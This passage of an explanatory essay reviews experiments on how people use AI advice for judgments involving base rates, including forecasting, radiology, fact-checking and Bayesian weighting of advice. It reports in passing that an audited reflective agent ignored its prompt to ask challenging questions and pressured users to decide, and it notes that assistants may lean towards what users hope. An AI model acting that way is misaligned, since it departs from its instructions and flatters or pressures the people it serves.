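| Decoy: fewer people choose the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Share of people who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

Requiring people to use AI significantly reduced three of the errors. On the question about births, the assistant could simply supply a number of roughly the right size, which may also be how the assistants in the 991-person trial helped. When using AI was optional, it clearly helped only with this question, probably because people are more willing to ask for a fact they lack than for advice on a choice that seems obvious.

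On the decoy question, the assistant made the error worse. When BIT tried out the question without the print-only option, the assistant sometimes warned that the expensive bundle was an anchor, and this warning favoured the cheap subscription. With the print-only option included, the assistant correctly described it as a decoy that pushes people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice.

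### People who gave up on the survey

The uneven dropout in the last row of the table is the experiment's main weakness. Replies took between one and ten seconds, and the typical time for the whole survey rose from six minutes without AI to nearly ten with required AI. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the 70% who finished the survey with the chats may have been more patient or careful than the 94% who finished without them. BIT found that people who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who left.

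By a rough calculation, about 24 of every 94 people who finished without AI would presumably have left if BIT had made them chat. If dropout explains the whole taxi result and the assistant had no effect, the missed flight must have shifted those 24 people's choices by about 95 points and everyone else's by 10. Nearly all of the people likely to leave would have had to let one trip decide the route, which seems unlikely. Dropout could more easily explain the sunk-cost result, since the same calculation requires a shift of just under 70 points.

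BIT made a more formal check that assumed the people who left would have given the most extreme answers possible. Under this assumption, some results could shrink substantially or even reverse. The choices were also hypothetical, and BIT treats what people say they would do as a likely upper bound on what they would really do.

### Executives and the Nvidia share price

*Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. The participants saw a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip maker, and privately forecast what its share price would be in a month. There was no correct answer on the screen for an assistant to point to. Some participants then discussed the question with their peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again.

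The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate. According to a news report on the study, *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average.

The finding about optimism is better supported than the finding about accuracy, which depends largely on how one share's price moved over one month, however many executives forecast it. Suppose that people start at $140, that ChatGPT moves them to $145 and that their peers move them to $138. If the price ends at $135, talking to peers looks helpful, but if it ends at $150, it looks harmful and ChatGPT looks helpful. Testing which kind of advice is generally more accurate would require forecasts of many shares over many months.

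The experiment also had no group of executives who reconsidered their forecasts alone. They might have become more cautious too, in which case consulting peers would explain less of the peer group's caution. The experiment shows that ChatGPT was worse than colleagues for this forecast, but not whether someone with no colleagues to ask should avoid it.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several causes, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and the authority people give to its answers. The first is plausible because language models asked to forecast returns directly are also too optimistic and expect shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. The researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen sharply, and Çelebi lists the lack of live market data among the experiment's limits. An assistant without such data has little to go on except the rise. It would have been useful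 to add a group that saw the spread of monthly returns across many shares, an outside view that neither ChatGPT nor the peers were set up to provide.

The explanation from authority is less certain. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. People judged the chatbot to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donated about the same in all three groups. So people don't always follow an advisor they rate highly, although they may hold firmer views about charity than about next month's share price.

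### Different ways of using the same assistants

Ming's 2026 pilot found that AI helped some forecasters and hurt others, and it avoids the problem of relying on a single question. The participants forecast live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Each team of three received ten questions at random from a set of 30 on economics, international relations and business, all resolving between November 2025 and January 2026. Members discussed the questions but entered their own probabilities. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 each had access to one of four language models.

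Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used the model. "Automators" adopted its answer with little thought of their own, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100 (lower is better).

| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
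| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |

Validators did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 25. The 95% confidence interval for their average is wide, from 20.6 to 42.7. Automators did better than people without AI but much worse than the models they supposedly copied. Even the weakest model scored 7.1, so Automators must have departed from the models' advice fairly often, and usually for the worse.

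Ming writes that the cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their score of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The interval around their score, 3.5 to 4.1, just includes the market's score. The cyborgs scored better than each of the four models alone, the best of which scored 4.6.

Ming did not assign the styles, so these differences don't show how people should use an assistant. The cyborgs also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, so they might have forecast well with any method. Sorting people afterwards is also a problem because, when a model is usually right, someone who clings to a different guess will usually be wrong and will also look as if they had consulted the model only to confirm that guess. With nine people in each of these two groups, some of whom may have been on the same team, a few stubborn forecasters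 could account for much of the result.

Across all styles, the 42 AI users scored an average of 13.6, compared with 14.7 for people without AI. Access to the models improved people's forecasts only slightly, even though the models scored 5.5 on their own.

The difficulty of the questions is also hard to judge. Two of the four models were small, with 8 billion parameters, and still scored 5.5 and 7.1. Many prediction-market questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and the answer is usually no. If only 7% of the events happened, always saying 7% would score 6.5. Ming does not report how many happened, so the low scores may reflect a sound base rate as much as insight into individual events. Questions also get easier as their deadlines approach, so the time of each forecast matters. Ming plans to fix the timing in a larger replication.

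### Answering before asking

Forming a view before consulting an assistant helped people in an experiment that assigned the order, although the validators' poor result might suggest the opposite. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two famous puzzles that most people are tempted to answer wrongly. One was the Monty Hall problem, which is about probability. A prize is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another that has nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference.

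People working alone got 33% of the answers right. People who had ChatGPT from the start got 49% right, and those who answered alone first and then again with ChatGPT got 67% right. This last group got only 38% right on their first answers, so the improvement came after they saw the advice.

The likely reason is that answering first made people more willing to ask. They could click on up to three prepared questions per puzzle, and they asked 1.33 on average, compared with 0.63 among people who had ChatGPT from the start. In that second group, 41 people asked 26 questions in all, so at least 15 never consulted an assistant that would have given them the right answer. Puzzles like these feel easy, and someone who feels sure has no reason to ask. People deciding on a taxi route after a missed flight may feel the same, which would explain why BIT's optional assistant made little difference.

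The experiment doesn't contradict Ming's pilot. ChatGPT was always right about the puzzles and could explain why, so people who compared its explanation with their own answer had a good chance of spotting any mistake they had made. Nobody can prove in the same way that a 20% forecast is better than a 60% one, and a person can easily ask for reasons to keep the 60%. Hussein Keke and colleagues also gave the more successful group two attempts at each puzzle, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

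### Assistants that withhold the answer

If people follow advice without thinking, an assistant that asks questions instead of giving answers might teach them to notice base rates themselves. BIT instructed its reflective assistant to respond with open questions, such as what the user was assuming, and allowed it to name common traps. The assistant did not significantly reduce the effect of the missed flight, the sunk cost or the anchor.

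The failure on births is unsurprising, because people can't work out how many babies are born each day by reflecting. Among people who saw the low anchor of 100, the reflective assistant lowered the typical estimate by about 300, further from the truth, while requiring people to use an AI that gave answers raised it by about 8,000. The taxi result is more disappointing, since both late rates were on the screen and people only had to look at them again. General questions about assumptions may be too vague to prompt people to do that. An assistant could ask how often each route makes drivers late, but BIT did not test such a specific question. The reflective assistant's one clear effect was to make people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent.

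Ming tried the same idea with 30 more people, using a weak open model retrained to prompt users to reason and never give answers. People who would probably have copied an ordinary assistant scored 14.9 instead of 10.4, so they did about as well as people without AI. Nine of the 30 people (30%) were cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 (21%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 to 2 out of 10, and in ordinary life they would presumably switch to an assistant that gives answers.

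An assistant may also fail to ask good questions even when its developers tell it to. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits a randomized trial in which an AI agent was supposed to help people reflect on a decision. The agent was prompted to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did. It did press people to decide, and when it repeated a request after an unsure answer, people made weaker commitments than when it waited. A disappointing result for a "reflective" assistant may therefore be weak evidence about reflection if the conversations contained hardly any challenge.

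### After people lose the assistant

BIT then took the assistant away and gave everyone two new questions to test whether good advice on one question helps people handle the next one alone. One question was about gym memberships with a decoy, and the other was about going to a badly reviewed film after buying the ticket. The earlier groups did not differ significantly on either. People who had received sensible advice about sunk costs a few minutes before were no better or worse at ignoring the price of the ticket. BIT did not include a new question about base rates.

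Other experiments found that AI use does harm later performance. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people. In two of them, people worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then tried three more without it. In one trial, the former AI users got 57% of the final problems right, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74%. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. The next trial corrected this with a test at the beginning, and the scores were 71% and 77%, a smaller but still significant difference.

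The loss was concentrated among the 61% of users who said they mainly asked GPT-5 for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. The groups started at a similar level, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents the loss.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such harm. They had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. On follow-up questions without the assistant, people who had used it did at least as well as those who hadn't. The less educated former users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with a gain of 1.24 while they had the assistant.

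The studies probably disagree in large part because they asked different kinds of follow-up questions. Cruces and colleagues asked people about the cause of the business problem they had just worked on, so anything they had read in the assistant's answer could still help. The fraction problems were new, and people who had copied answers had missed the practice. Knowing the failure rate of restaurants after an assistant looks it up is like the business task, while remembering to look for a base rate in a later, different kind of decision is more like the fraction problems. No experiment so far has tested whether people learn to do that from a chatbot.

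A study of a simpler kind of AI shows that people can also absorb a wrong base rate without noticing. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 46 people decided whether patients with vague symptoms had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants knew from the instructions that colds are extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw a screening tool's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Each person used two tools, with 60 patients per tool. One tool had learned from equal numbers of cases of all three diseases, and the other mostly from dengue cases.

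Advice from the tool with equal numbers lowered the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the dengue-heavy tool raised them by about 58%. People who used the dengue-heavy tool also gradually chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice. They seem to have distrusted this tool, since they followed it less when it was right, but they still came to think dengue was more common.

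Neither tool had a realistic base rate. Even the better one was trained on equal numbers of cases of each illness, as if dengue were as common as a cold. The experiment was also small, and the tools were statistical classifiers that could not provide explanations or prevalence figures. But a chatbot that mentions a frightening illness every time a user asks about a headache could have a similar effect.

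### Why the results differ

The results disagree mostly because the advice varied in quality. Gemini could tell from the taxi question how to solve it, and ChatGPT always solved the puzzles, so people who listened did better. The advice on the decoy question was poor, and people who listened did worse. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested an extreme case of poor advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They wrote difficult questions that the AI would get wrong and always let people decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it and were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people rely on the AI less but did not remove the effect.

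This matters for base rates because there are often no good figures for unusual projects. An assistant will usually offer a number anyway, while a person deciding alone may admit this.

The results also depend on which model gives the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) compared recommendations for pension portfolios and reports that GPT-4 Turbo moved people towards higher risk and return, while GPT-4o moved them towards lower risk and return. Neither significantly improved the return people could expect for the risk they took. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded that AI advice makes investors take more risk, or that it makes them take less. The finding about executives and Nvidia may be just as specific to the version of ChatGPT they used.

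When a model forecasts better than people do, adding their judgment to its forecast can make the result less accurate. In a tournament on which technology ventures would raise the most money, the best of 346 managers and three trained investors picked the winner in about three out of five comparisons, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in nearly four out of five. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes an "augmentation trap", in which combining human and AI judgments gave worse results than using the AI alone. Ming's automators, who scored worse than any of the models, may have fallen into this trap.

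*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition in which 1,085 people forecast 398 geopolitical events over eight months. Skilled forecasters who saw forecasts from statistical models did better than those who saw only historical data. People can estimate base rates from historical data, but even skilled forecasters seem to benefit when the data have already been turned into a forecast.

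Finally, people's responses to AI advice vary with what they believed beforehand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI classifier then labelled the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. They hardly changed their answers when the AI confirmed a strong belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one.

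People who were nearly certain moved further than people who were unsure. Bayes' rule implies a different pattern if the label is equally informative each time. With a likelihood ratio of 4, someone at 50% should rise 30 points to 80%, but someone at 5% should rise only about 12 points, to 17%. Large shifts from near-certainty help when a founder is confident without good reason and the assistant gives the failure rate for such ventures, but they do harm when someone correctly starts from a very low base rate and the assistant confidently presents the case as an exception.

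## How people combine AI advice with what they already believe

Suppose that a founder gives her restaurant a 70% chance of surviving, an assistant that has looked up similar restaurants says 30%, and she settles on 58%. Psychologists measure how far she moved by the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (58 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.3

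A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. A negative weight means she moved away from it, perhaps because she distrusts the advisor. The formula is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, so it can't describe people who hear exactly what they already thought.

### How far people move

The founder's 0.3 is typical. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies AI advice to pathologists, cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, found that people moved further when the advisor seemed better. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

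People seem to give AI advisors about the same weight as human ones. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares two AI advisors with a human expert in an experiment with 69 people. Participants gave the two AIs 6 and 3 percentage points less weight than the expert, and neither difference was significant. But the sample is small, and for the AI with the 6-point difference, the p-value of 0.178 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 14 points less weight than the expert to 3 points more.

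In the pension experiment, 400 employees in South Korea chose a portfolio, saw a randomly assigned recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and could then revise their choice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* reports that the final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. This figure leaves out changes that people would have made anyway on a second look, because it compares people who received different advice.

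Nineteen percent of the participants did not revise their answers, and those who did moved about halfway toward the AI's recommendation on average. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

People also give AI less weight when they trust themselves more. In the experiment on guessing ages from photographs, Kovach and colleagues estimated that someone who was 30 points more confident in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 8 percentage points less weight. Someone who thought the AI was 30 points more accurate gave it about 10 percentage points more. Giving AI less weight when confident would be sensible if confident people were also more accurate, but a founder's confidence is weak evidence that her restaurant will succeed.

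### The right weight

*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 50% as a reasonable weight for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. That benchmark also assumes that the advisor and the person are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate combination is

best weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

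Someone whose typical error is twice the advisor's has four times the error variance and should move 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the way towards the advisor's estimate. They should usually move further if their first estimate is also biased, as most people's forecasts of their own projects are. A founder who moves 30% of the way towards a well-supported base rate keeps most of her optimism.

How much weight a person should give an assistant's advice depends on what she already knows. She should move a long way toward the assistant's estimate if she is guessing, but much less if she has a signed contract that the assistant doesn't know about. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people don't make this adjustment, and give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* describes the evidence from that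 work as showing that the weight changes only weakly with how informative the person's own knowledge and the algorithm's advice are.

### Radiologists and an AI that was better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts weigh AI predictions by having 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, that gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists were told that it used only the X-ray.

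Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, with both, and with neither. Some judged the same patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

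The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average combined gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had already, with good reason, almost ruled a condition out. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and understood the AI would do no worse on average after seeing its predictions, since they could always ignore them.

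To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log of final odds = d × log of own odds + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. In the model that fitted best, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 therefore multiplied them by only 4^0.26, or about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

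But giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct probability than before. The same model also suggests that the radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI estimates a 30% probability for one patient. Compared with the base rate, this looks like evidence for the condition, since it raises the odds almost fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7. But a radiologist who has already noticed the faint shadow behind the AI's estimate has counted most of that evidence. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, though by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

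### Counting the same evidence twice

The same thing can happen in a chat. Suppose that 10% of restaurants like the founder's succeed, so the odds of success are 1:9. She has run a trial month with full bookings, which is four times as likely for a restaurant that will succeed as for one that will fail. Her odds become 4:9, or 31%. When she tells the assistant about the bookings, it replies that demand looks strong. If she treats this reply as new evidence of the same strength, her odds become 16:9, or 64%. This second increase is unjustified because the reply only repeats her own evidence, and the assistant may also lean towards what its user hopes.

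Discounting and double counting are opposite errors, so they can partly cancel. In the table, the assistant's message has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, and the share of it that the founder already knew varies. In the last column, she gives the message the radiologists' weight of 0.26 and leaves her own odds unchanged.

| What the message contains | Correct estimate | If she counts all of it as new | If she gives it a weight of 0.26 |
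|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own evidence | 31% | 64% | 39% |
| Half her own evidence, half new | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| Only new evidence | 64% | 64% | 39% |

A fixed low weight gives an estimate that is too high in the first row and too low in the other two. So a low weight on advice isn't always a mistake, and telling people to trust AI more would make the estimate in the first row worse. She needs to know how much of the advice is new to her. She can find out by asking the assistant for a base rate before she describes her plans, or by asking which facts its estimate depends on.

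Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when double counting makes advice worse than none. Their answer depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps.
- With a lot of overlap, the person never does best with advice. Either the person or the AI should decide alone, depending on which is better.

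They also show that the overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, if it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, so better models would not remove the problem by themselves. This work is theoretical and includes no experiment, and it assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. Still, it suggests why base rates are worth asking an assistant for. A founder knows a great deal about her own restaurant but usually very little about how hundreds of others fared, so a base rate overlaps much less with what she knows than a comment on her plan does.

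### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Some people make the opposite mistake to the radiologists and accept whatever an AI suggests. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that this is base-rate neglect. An AI's suggestion is evidence, like a positive medical test. If people accept it without asking how common the outcome is, they leave out the prior odds.

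Take an AI that labels restaurants "will succeed" or "will fail". It gives the first label to 80% of those that later succeed and 20% of those that fail. With a base rate of 10%, a restaurant labelled "will succeed" has this chance of success:

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two errors. One is to treat the AI's 80% success rate at spotting restaurants that will succeed as the chance that this restaurant will succeed. The other is to assume without thinking that success and failure were equally likely before the AI gave its advice. In this example, both errors lead to an answer of 80%.

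The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with what they already believed, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own odds. If the argument were true in general, they would have given the AI's evidence too much. But they were experts with an X-ray in front of them, and a user with no view of her own may behave differently.

Hospital records provide a second, rougher test. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. Someone who uses the base rate should be more sceptical of positive results when a condition is uncommon. For example, if 10% of patients have a clot and the AI correctly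 classifies 90% of patients with a clot and 95% of those without, its negative results are right 99% of the time and its positive results only 67%.

The radiologists' scepticism is therefore in the direction Bayes' rule implies. But the share of positive results they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, although patient mortality did not change.

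The experiment with the dengue-heavy screening tool fits the argument better, because the tool's advice moved people towards a disease they knew to be very rare in Europe. A direct test would give people the same AI suggestion with two different base rates, as in the lawyers and engineers problem, and check whether their odds change in proportion. None of these studies did that, so the argument is plausible for some users but doesn't describe over-reliance in general.

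It also applies less well to chatbots than to classifiers. A classifier's label, such as "will succeed", leaves the user to add the base rate, but a chatbot's estimate of 31% may already include it. If it does, a user who combines the estimate with the 10% base rate counts the base rate twice and gets odds of 4:81, or about 5%. The user therefore has to ask which reference class, if any, the estimate started from.

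Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that would combine the user's own estimate with the AI's advice. The user first states how probable the outcome is, then sees the AI's suggestion, its error rates, and then the combined probability. A slider shows how the combined probability changes with the user's first estimate. They ask for a probability rather than confidence because one can change without the other. In the older psychology experiments, people who heard that their evidence was unreliable became less confident in their prediction but did not move it towards the base rate.

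### How often the advisor is wrong

An advisor's mistakes also have a base rate, and choosing a reference class for them is just as difficult. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) built an AI that searches the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and tested it on 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. A person who knew only these two figures would do best to accept all of the AI's verdicts.

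The AI also reported its confidence, based on how often it reached the same verdict across 50 runs. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. On the remaining sentences, the AI's accuracy works out to about 92%. Its overall error rate of 12% therefore greatly understated how often it was wrong on the low-confidence sentences and overstated how often it was wrong on the rest.

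To judge how far to trust an assistant's advice, a founder needs to know how often it is right about ventures like hers, rather than how well it does on exams, but usually nobody has measured this. The tests on recalled population rates suggest that a figure for a narrow group deserves less trust than one for a whole country, even if the assistant states both equally confidently.

### Showing sources or a verdict

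Jain and colleagues then tested what an assistant should show people to help them when the AI's verdict is right without misleading them when it is wrong. They gave ten groups of about 70 people different parts of the AI's output and looked at the results for the 280 hard sentences.

Only one display made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. It showed search results and quotations from the web pages, without any reasoning or verdict. People who saw it were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right on 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be chance.

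Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people without help. A verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, while a verdict alone did not lower it by a statistically significant amount. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

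This is probably because people can check a quotation against the sentence, and the quotation may contain the right answer even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The AI's explanation is harder to check and repeats the AI's mistake. This may also be why the short explanations in the pension experiment made no difference, since they gave people nothing to check.

Later, when people from the same pool had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. The experiment also favours sources over verdicts because it covers sentences where the AI was less accurate than people. Where an AI is much more accurate than its users, hiding its verdict could cause more errors than it prevents.

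The participants in these experiments weren't estimating base rates, but the principle carries over easily. A founder who is told only "31%" gets the advisor's conclusion with nothing to check. If she is told that "of 240 new restaurants in this city's licence records, 24 were still open after five years", she can look up the records and compare them with her own case. She can see that the class includes takeaways, for instance, and ask for a narrower one.

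### When a person and an AI do better together

These results help explain the findings of a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues summarize as showing that people and AI together often do worse than one of the two alone. Working together was more likely to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, or when the AI did only part of it. If the AI is better, people have to recognize its mistakes without overruling its correct answers, and the radiologists could not do this reliably.

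Later work has had more success by not leaving individuals to decide how much weight to give the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and used people's majority vote when it was not. This method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Showing people the quotations raised its accuracy to 91.3%. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that, in their data, it was best to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

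A market can also determine how much weight human and AI judgments get. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside simple AI agents on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replication attempts, which gave them something like a reference class, and the people could read the papers. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat agent-only markets, but not in marketing or education. Each of the six fields had only five studies, so one or two surprising results could determine the outcome for a field.

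Neither method is much use to the founder, who can't hand her decision to an AI or open a market in her restaurant. For her, an assistant is worth consulting if it improves her estimate, even if the assistant alone would have done better. How well she judges her own accuracy may matter as much as the assistant's quality. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI, and a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues in which experience did not reliably predict who gained.

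### Setting aside a forecast of 1%

In a July 2026 essay on AI forecasting systems, Scott Alexander describes rejecting AI advice himself. He asked two of the systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander writes that he had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He admits that this is "a bad look", because he complains in the same essay that other people will be too stubborn to trust such forecasts.

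His first reason is that the systems have a record of forecasting elections and wars in the next year, but much less of one on strange, long-term events. This is a fair point about reference classes, since the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the systems match superforecasters also comes from questions that could be scored within its benchmark. His second reason is that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. This is weaker, because whether two governments sign a treaty depends at least as much on diplomacy as on the course of AI.

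Doubt about the systems justifies only part of a move from their forecast of 1% to one's own estimate of 10%. Suppose someone would have said 10% without the forecast, and sees one chance in five that the forecast is worthless. Their estimate should then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. To get from 1% to 10% by Bayes' rule, they would need evidence that the systems had missed and that was 11 times as likely if a treaty was coming as if it was not. Private knowledge of serious negotiations might be strong enough, but belonging to the campaign is not, and the systems could read about the campaign online.

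Agreement between the two systems should not count for too much either. Such systems are usually built on the same few leading models and can read the same websites, so the second forecast is only partly independent of the first.

A good way to check a rejection like this is to ask whether the person would have rejected a welcome answer for the same reason. Alexander had asked the same two systems whether a new charity project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, and he was impressed. That question is also unusual and long-term, and nobody can score it for years. He did have a human forecast for comparison, but getting one for the treaty would have been better than dismissing the 1%.

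He also didn't need to reject the forecast to keep supporting the treaty. If the campaign could raise the chance from 1% to 2%, and the treaty would prevent a great enough harm, the work could be worth its cost. Accepting the low figure would mainly affect how the movement should divide its money between this plan and others.
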